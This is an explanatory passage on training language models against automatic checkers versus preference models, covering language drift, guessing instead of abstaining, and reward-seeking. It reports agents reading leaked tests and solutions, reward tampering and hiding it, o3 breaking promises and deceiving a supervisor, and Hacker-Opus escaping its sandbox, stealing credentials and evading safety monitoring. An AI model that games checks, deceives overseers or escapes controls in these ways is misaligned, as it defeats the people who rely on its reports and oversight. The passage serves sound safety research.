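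A smaller experiment gives better evidence of drift. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on readable examples and then with reinforcement learning, during which it increasingly mixed languages. In a second run, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, and the model's language use stayed stable. With the extra reward, the model scored about the same in mathematics but slightly lower in coding. Mixing languages may have helped a little with code, or the second reward may have diluted the first. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people find reasoning in one language easier to read.

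The language reward influences training most on problems the policy has already mastered. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct, four with reasoning entirely in English and four with 98% of the words in English. With the checker alone, every advantage would be zero. Adding the language reward gives a standard deviation of 0.01, so the first four responses get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. This gap is as large as the one between right and wrong answers in a group where half are correct.

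Counting words does not measure whether reasoning is clear, however, so DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked the results. The model that became R1 learned to imitate thousands of these examples before its own reinforcement learning. Its scores at each stage show which kind of training improved which quality. In the table, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and ArenaHard, like AlpacaEval 2.0, uses a language model to compare responses.

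| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| After imitating readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After training with checkers and the language reward | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After a second, broader round of imitation | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After the final stage, which added preference models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

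Training with automatic checkers raised the mathematics score by 15 points and hardly changed the other three scores, so the style the model had learned by imitation mostly survived. Faults can survive too. The Olmo 3 model that became more flattering during preference training stayed that way through RLVR, and Tülu 3 kept the heavier formatting it had learned from preferences.

The final stage brought the largest gains on the two comparison tests. Part of the ArenaHard gain may reflect similar grading in training and testing, because DeepSeek used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect the judgments that trained its helpfulness model.

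Math and coding tasks also give a policy little practice in handling dangerous requests. DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, and used it in the final stage of training. DeepSeek rated the finished model's safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's.

Tone is still a weak point in some current models. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra in November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". He did not attribute the problem to automatic grading. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the remark and reports mostly negative feedback on Astra.

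### Guessing instead of admitting doubt

A checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, so "I don't know" never gets a positive advantage. If a policy's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 on average and saying "I don't know" earns 0. Suppose four of the eight responses in a group guess and four say "I don't know". There is a 34% chance that at least one guess is right. If exactly one is, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven responses, including all four that said "I don't know", each get −0.38. If none is right, all the advantages are zero.

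*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The paper mainly criticizes benchmarks, and it finds that nine of ten popular ones grade this way. The same reasoning applies when the grade is a training reward.

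Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers. If people want a model to answer only when it is more than *t* confident, a correct answer should earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*). An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A guess with a 10% chance of being right would lose 8 points on average, while an answer with a 95% chance would gain 0.5. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its target, so that a model knows when guessing is worthwhile.

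False answers first arise in pretraining, before any checker is used. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a pretraining corpus appear there only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Preference models didn't reliably reward doubt either. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but the match was worse after RLHF. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one preference model led policies to invent more details, and another led them to leave most factual questions unanswered. But Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF reduced common misconceptions.

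Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when training with a checker leads small models to bluff. In one task, a model reads a Python function and calls it correct or buggy. To report a bug, it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. One function was supposed to compute a term of an arithmetic progression but subtracted 2 instead of 1, so on one input it returned 7 instead of 9. Tests can never fully confirm that a function is correct, so the model was rewarded for answering "correct" without any check of that answer.

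Let *b* be the payment for saying "correct", *r* the payment for a confirmed bug, and *p* the chance that the model's evidence of a bug holds up. On a buggy function, an honest attempt pays better on average than a bluff if

*p* × *r* > *b*

For one of the coding models, *p* was 0.735 before training. If bluffing paid 1, a confirmed bug had to pay more than 1.36.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven setups, and no run in which honesty earned more reward ended in bluffing. Some runs just below the threshold also stayed honest, because training with the checker improved the models' evidence and so raised *p*. To test this explanation, the researchers ran a control on logic puzzles that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with a checker ended honest, and none of the runs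 with random rewards did.

Increasing the reward for honesty helps only up to a point. When *p* × *r* was three times *b*, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A penalty for wrong answers can also be too large. In another setup, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved 70% of grade-school math problems could answer or say "I don't know". The rule predicts that it should stop answering if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 points. It kept answering at a penalty of about 2.9, but at about 9 it answered at most 3% of the problems. Kalai and colleagues' formula gives a 9-point penalty for a 90% confidence target, so ideally the model would still have answered the problems it was almost sure to get right.

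If 0/1 rewards alone determined how often models guess, that rate would change little from one model to the next at a developer that kept training against checkers. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), penalizes wrong answers. The firm calculates how often each model guessed instead of abstaining on the questions it didn't answer correctly. When the benchmark launched, all but three models were more likely to make up an answer to a difficult question than to get it right.

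Yet a company can change its models' rate greatly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a drop of 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other training choices therefore seem to matter too, although the figure does not show which ones.

Public rankings create some of the pressure to guess, though this has begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now bases 10% of a model's overall score on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% on not guessing. A model that can reliably answer half the questions, and would guess a tenth of the rest correctly, earns 5.5 of those 15 points if it always guesses and 10 if it abstains instead.

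### From exploiting text to exploiting files

A model can flatter a preference model only by changing its answer. An agent that works on a computer can also read or change files, sometimes including the tests, the reference solution or the grading program. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured how often agents use such files. They used 89 tasks in which an agent works through typed commands, left the reference solution and the tests in a folder the agent could reach, and logged every access. Each agent did the tasks under five different instructions. The table gives the share of tasks on which it used the solution or the tests.

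| Model | No instruction | Warned not to exploit flaws | Told of a possible leak | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

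Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because developers can forbid cheating but usually don't know which flaws an agent will find. The warning cut the rate roughly in half for four of the models and failed with Gemini. More specific instructions worked better, but they require someone to already know about the flaw.

These rates can undercount reward hacking because the log misses any exploit that does not touch the planted files. But opening a file is not always an attempt to deceive. In one case, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. A note in the folder described the contents but did not explicitly forbid reading them, so an agent with no other instruction might have treated them as ordinary documentation.

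Agents used the files more often on harder tasks, but half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run. This suggests that agents often found the files while looking around rather than after failing at the task.

A model's cheating rate also depends heavily on the benchmark. Roth and colleagues ran all the models except Gemini on two other benchmarks. On the first, where the tests contradict the instructions, the four models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On the second, they cheated on at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 had the highest rate in the table but the lowest on the first of these benchmarks.

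None of this shows that training against checkers caused the behavior, because Roth and colleagues did not vary how the models were trained. Developers made two separate changes, replacing preference models with checkers and giving policies tools.

| Reward | Policy can only write text | Policy can also use a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model or model judge | It can pad or flatter | It could also alter files that the judge relies on |
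| Checker | It can give a wrong answer that passes | It could also read or alter the tests |

R1-Zero's math training belongs in the lower left cell. Its policy had a checker but no tools, so it could exploit the reward only through the text it wrote. An agent with tools and a model judge belongs in the upper right, because it could still change the files the judge reads. Whether a system belongs in the second column therefore depends on what the policy can access, whichever kind of reward developers use. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this view by planting similar opportunities for exploitation in text games, which have no unit tests.

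Checkers still contribute indirectly. They made it practical to train agents on long coding tasks, and their verdicts often depend on files on the agent's machine. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a method in which one model looks for ways to cheat a checker and another repairs it. On KernelBench, which tests writing fast programs for graphics chips, the repairs cut the success rate of known exploits from 62% to 0% without reducing the pass rate of honest solutions. On Terminal Bench, the source of the 89 tasks, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%, perhaps because an agent there can change much more of the computer. Developers could also run the checker on a separate machine and keep the solutions off the agent's, which would protect a model judge's evidence too.

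### What limits a run now

Good checkers allow much longer training runs than preference models do. Lambert writes that developers may go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, compared with once or twice in ordinary training on example answers. Lambert also writes that most projects in mathematics and code now do without a learned reward model because policies in these areas are robust to overoptimization, but that is too strong as a general claim, given the train-sorting task and the "python" fault.

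The KL penalty often does little to limit drift. In Wolf and colleagues' first round of RLHF, a KL divergence of about 200 was enough to push a small policy's average gold score below zero. With DeepSeek's β of 0.001, a divergence of 200 subtracts only 0.2 from the reward, a fifth of what one correct answer earns. The penalty also reset to zero each time DeepSeek replaced the frozen copy from which drift is measured, and some teams drop the penalty entirely.

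Computing time now limits training more directly. R1-Zero's training took about 198 hours on 512 graphics chips, or about 101,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000. The Olmo team's last run for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took nearly four weeks on 220 chips, or at most 148,000 chip-hours.

Slow checks can make a long run impractical. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long.

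How long a run can continue also depends on the supply of problems that the policy has not yet mastered. Harder problems can extend a run, and so can longer responses, as R1-Zero's jump after step 8,200 suggests. Developers may still have to stop when they discover an exploit, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of training. The checker's reward keeps rising during an exploit, so developers have to find the problem some other way.

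Longer runs also give unscored habits more time to grow. Suppose a habit appears in 1% of responses and each training step raises its odds by 0.05%. After 400 steps it would appear in 1.2% of responses, which probably nobody would notice. After 10,400 steps it would appear in about 65%. A real habit would not grow at a constant rate, but the example shows how a drift too small to matter in a short RLHF run can spread to most responses in a long one.

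### What a later preference stage can restore

Preference models were never a dependable defense against these problems. They rewarded padding and flattery, and their effect on honesty varied from one model to another. They failed in long runs, so developers had to keep runs short, which also limited how much policies learned. A developer who removes the preference model therefore loses less than a list of its functions suggests, and can bring it back for a short final stage, as DeepSeek did.

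Such a stage can work only if earlier training has left the relevant abilities in place. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on ten models that had learned to bluff about logic puzzles. They used a probe, a simple formula fitted to the starting model's internal activity to distinguish true claims from false ones. Given one puzzle of each kind from a bluffing model, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The models still represented the distinction, although their answers no longer reflected it. This suggests that later training could restore honest answers without teaching the distinction again, at least for small models on this task.

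Changing the order of training can also prevent some of the loss. On harder puzzles, three runs rewarded bluffing too generously from the start, and their share of honest answers fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained the same starting model first with rewards only for answers backed by valid proofs, and then with the generous reward. In three runs, the share of honest answers never fell below 67%. A developer may do better to establish good behavior before a long run than to repair it afterward.

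A final preference stage restores only qualities of the text that the preference model scores. DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only the summary at the end of each response, so that the reward would interfere less with the reasoning before it. This reward could make R1's answers more pleasant without making its reasoning clearer. Similarly, a preference model that scores only an agent's final message can give a high score to a polite and accurate summary even if the agent copied the solution from a file.

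## Whether training against checkers makes models pursue the reward itself

An agent that copies a solution from a file may only have a habit of looking through folders, or it may have guessed that a program will grade its work, worked out what the program checks, and tried to satisfy it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a checker, a preference model or a system that monitors the model after release.

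Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, and a model can do either one without the other. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

| | Acts on beliefs about the grader | Does not think about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Gets reward in an unintended way** | A coding model concludes that hard-coding the expected outputs will score higher, and does so | A program playing a boat-racing game circles forever, collecting points |
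| **Does the task as intended** | A coding model decides against hard-coding because a grader would probably catch it | A coding model simply solves the problem |

A reward-seeker, meaning a model that pursues the reward itself, can behave well as long as it expects a competent grader, but it may misbehave when it expects no grader or one it can fool. Further training may not help, because a reward-seeker writes the same responses as a model that shares its developers' aims whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. If developers penalize the misconduct they catch, a reward-seeker may learn only which behavior graders penalize.

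### Why checkers might encourage it

A large RLVR run covers thousands of tasks with different checkers. A narrow trick, such as writing the word "python", earns reward from only one faulty checker, but a model that works out what each checker rewards and produces it earns reward from all of them. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect reward-seeking to become more common as developers do more reinforcement learning.

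However, doing what the designers wanted also earns the reward on every task with an accurate checker. Suppose a policy can pass 60% of its tasks by doing them properly, and another 5% only by exploiting a fault in the tests. Doing every task properly earns an average reward of 0.60, while satisfying the checker by any means earns 0.65. If the developers repair the faulty tests, the advantage disappears. Thinking about the grader might then slightly reduce the reward, since it uses up part of the response.

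The same argument applies to preference models, since RLHF also rewards a policy for output that its grader scores highly. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained by RLHF may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, while a coding model trained by RLVR may be most aware of what earns it in code.

Models can learn to pursue high scores from a preference model. An Anthropic team trained a language model to exploit the biases of RLHF preference models while hiding that it was doing so, then had four groups investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open version in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. But the researchers created this objective on purpose, so the model provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF would produce it.

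The two rewards may still encourage different ways of earning a high score. A policy can satisfy a preference model's fixed preferences by habit, without representing a grader at all. Tests differ from task to task, so exploiting many of them may require working out each time what they check. Varied checkers may therefore reward explicit reasoning about graders more than preference models do. This is a conjecture, and most of the experiments examine only what happens when policies can cheat their checkers.

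### Training on tasks that allow cheating

Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic experiment, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. The Anthropic team first told models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. It then trained them on coding environments where the cheats worked, taken from Anthropic's production runs. The models learned to cheat, as expected, but they also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the training, such as by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code. Later safety training with RLHF on chat-like prompts improved their behavior in chat-like tests, but they still misbehaved when working as agents.

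Stopping the models from cheating during training helped, as did using more varied prompts in the RLHF safety training. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer goes against its instructions, so the model is less likely to generalize from cheating to disobedience. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still leave undesirable behavior.

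*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a reproduction with open models and tools, also found that misconduct spread beyond the training tasks. One of its most misaligned models, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, had learned about the cheats from documents, but the most serious individual examples came from models that had learned about the cheats in the prompt.

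In August 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a larger experiment. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, at length on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable, and called the result Hacker-Opus. In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus escaped its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even after describing one of those systems as real. The model they started from never carried out an unauthorized attack in the same simulations. Hacker-Opus also tampered with its own reward, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader and tried to evade safety monitoring.

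Without a clear grader, or any misconduct that would earn a high reward, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode (a single attempt at a task). When it did misbehave, its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. Ordinary alignment tests barely revealed the problem because many offer no score to pursue.

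A model that cares only about the current episode can still do harm, since a single episode was long enough for Hacker-Opus to attack other people's computers. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher recalls that a common reaction to early findings about OpenAI's o3 was to find such a model less worrying than one with long-term plans. A model with no aims beyond the episode would at least have no reason to behave well today in order to gain power later.

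Meinke gives a similar explanation for an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meinke infers that the agents generalized from a pursuit of high scores, since breaking into that company had surely never earned reward in training. The Hacker-Opus simulations, one of which imitated this incident, make the explanation more plausible, but they cannot show what training made OpenAI's agents act this way.

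### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to measure reward-seeking, because a model can act on a belief it never writes down. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Højmark and colleagues, who describe this result, instead changed what models believed about their graders and tested whether the models' behavior changed accordingly.

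They did this with invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One set described a grader that gives higher scores to Python code written with list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list. Another described users who prefer ordinary loops. The team trained one copy of a model on both sets, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both styles are equally correct. The measure is

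gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed only users' preferences would have a negative gap.

The documents have to give the grader and someone else conflicting preferences. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that began writing comprehensions could have been trying to please the user. The documents also described what the parties wanted but not how AI models behaved, so that a model would have no example to imitate.

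The team tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, trained one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other coding tests, the version trained to please the user appeared to favor the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favored the grader.

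They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of o3 that included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three style choices, six pairings of authorities and both directions. On average over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew during the run, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, though they should have grown too if later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents. The trend was strong on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

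In one test of honesty, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
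|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time, so reading that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty hardly changed its behavior. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the lying. In one transcript, the model recalled the leadership's position, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and decided to deceive the supervisor. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

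The documents also made honesty more prominent in general. On the early checkpoint, both versions lowered the rate of broken promises well below its previous level. Comparing the two copies is therefore more informative than looking at either rate alone.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by RLVR on coding tasks with exploitable unit tests. Both had learned to pass by changing the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The documents never mentioned test files, so learning one way to cheat had apparently made the models more responsive to graders in general. The smaller change in Kimi fits Redwood's impression that it had a weaker tendency to reward hack.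 The documents may also have influenced Kimi less because the grader and the leadership in them belonged to OpenAI.

These results come mostly from short programming tasks, and the evidence of growth over time comes from one training run. The released o3 had safety training, which these checkpoints lacked.

### The failed replication on Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a good model for checking the o3 result because its developers published versions from before and after RLVR and documented the training between them. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project for a course in AI safety research, repeated the method on these versions and did not find the increase in reward-seeking.

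This counts against the claim that any training against checkers makes a model a reward-seeker. It is weaker evidence about longer runs at the leading companies. OpenAI has not published the length of o3's run, so nobody outside the company can compare it with Olmo's. A smaller model may also have a vaguer idea of what a grader is, in which case documents about graders would affect it less.

The method can fail to detect reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find a training recipe and document style that worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean little reward-seeking or a poor setup. Models sometimes recalled the documents when asked about them but not while writing code. A replication could address this by first training an Olmo model to seek graders' approval and confirming that the method detects that behavior.

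The two Olmo results are compatible. In the reproduction of the 2025 Anthropic experiment, models had information about specific cheats and were trained in environments where those cheats worked. vigji studied Olmo's ordinary training, for which the developers had filtered the tasks and tests. Together, the results suggest that whether a checker can be exploited matters more than whether checking is automatic, though the experiments measured different kinds of behavior.

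### How a trait spreads during training

A trait can become common because it earns reward or because it happens to accompany something else that does. Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation to keep track of such changes, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a trait, such as reasoning about the grader, and mark each possible response 1 if it has the trait and 0 if it does not.
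2. After an update, divide each response's new probability by its old one. The ratio corresponds to an organism's relative number of offspring.
3. Calculate the covariance between this ratio and the trait, weighting responses by their old probabilities. The result is exactly the change in the trait's frequency.

If responses gain probability in proportion to their reward, as they approximately do in a small update with separate parameters, the change is

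step size × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where p is the share of responses with the trait. In the earlier example, satisfying the checker earned 0.65 and doing every task properly earned 0.60. With a step size of 1, one update raises the share of checker-focused responses by 0.45 percentage points if it starts at 10%, and by 1.25 points if it starts at 50%. If the share is zero, nothing happens.

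*Trait Hitchhiking* demonstrates this in a small simulation where a hidden quality determines the reward and the trait has no effect on the reward. The trait can still spread if it tends to occur in high-quality responses. Reward-seeking in o3 could therefore have grown because it occurred alongside longer or more careful reasoning, even if thinking about graders did not help the model earn reward.

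Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can act on the cause of a bad trait. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

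A simple invented model shows how this could happen. In each environment, a policy starts with a 1% chance of using a solution that works only there and a 0.01% chance of reward-seeking, which works everywhere. Otherwise it fails. Each round of training multiplies the weight of the strategies that succeed in that environment by 1.1, and developers can run 100 rounds in total. A strategy's final share is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

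| Number of environments | Rounds in each | Local solution | Reward-seeking | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 50 | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| 10 | 10 | 1% | 58% | 41% |

With one environment, both successful strategies get 100 rounds of reinforcement, so the local solution stays 100 times as common. With ten environments, each local solution gets only 10 rounds, which multiply its weight by 2.6, while reward-seeking still gets all 100, which multiply its weight by almost 13,800. The example assumes that reinforcement in one environment carries over fully to the others. If nothing carried over, reward-seeking would have no advantage.

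*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it was very unlikely at the start, as long as the training is diverse enough.

The weak point in this argument is that other strategies also work everywhere, such as understanding a request and carrying it out well. Pretrained models probably start with far more of that strategy than of reward-seeking, and variety alone would strengthen both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favor, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It adds that techniques such as inoculation prompting can help aligned motivations earn nearly as much reward as any other. Repairing faulty checkers has a similar effect, because it removes the cases in which a reward-seeker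 earns more.

None of these equations has a term for whether the reward comes from a program or a neural network. Training with a preference model on many kinds of prompts would also favor general strategies.

### The comparison that is missing

The experiments differ in what they can isolate:

| Experiment | Comparison | What could explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues' models | Training with and without successful cheating | Learning to cheat |
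| Hacker-Opus | Before and after training on exploitable environments | Exploitable checkers, long training or both |
| o3, tested by Højmark and colleagues | Early and late in one run | More reinforcement learning, and whatever else changed during it |
| Redwood's reward hackers | Before and after RLVR with exploitable tests | Exploitable checkers, further training or both |
| Olmo 3, tested by vigji | Before and after ordinary RLVR | No increase to explain |

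No row includes a matching model trained for as long against a preference model. To isolate the effect of verifiable reward, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, some against checkers and others against a preference model. They would also need a sound and an exploitable version of each reward, because otherwise a difference between the copies might only reflect how easy the grader was to fool. They could then use contrasting documents to change what each copy believed about its grader.

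The nearest existing case comes from Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), in which researchers trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The model first learned to flatter users by echoing their political views, a typical fault of preference training, and later to alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Finally, the researchers gave it access to a copy of the code that set its own reward, which they had not trained it to change.

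The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful, and not on the series, never changed its reward in 100,000 trials, compared with about 137 times expected at the first model's rate. Retraining the first model to stop flattering users greatly reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. Adding training against a preference model for helpful, honest and harmless behavior made no significant difference.

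Flattery can therefore be the first step toward tampering, which supports the view that this danger is not limited to checkers. But the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training and gave it a private place to plan. The later stages also rewarded cheating unrelated to flattery. The researchers did not train a second model on an equivalent series with only checker exploits, so the experiment cannot show which kind of reward leads to tampering more readily.

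Results from Olmo 3 hint that the two kinds of training could have opposite effects. Researchers ran its published checkpoints on safety benchmarks and measured how often the model wrote that it might be under evaluation. Such remarks were rare in pretraining, rose when the model imitated example responses, fell sharply during preference training with DPO, and rose again during RLVR. About three more weeks of RLVR on the same data roughly doubled their frequency in the 32-billion-parameter model. However, a model can notice a test without trying to please its grader, and DPO is a different method from RLHF. Researchers could test this more directly by applying the contrasting documents to the same checkpoints before and after DPO, and before and after RLVR.
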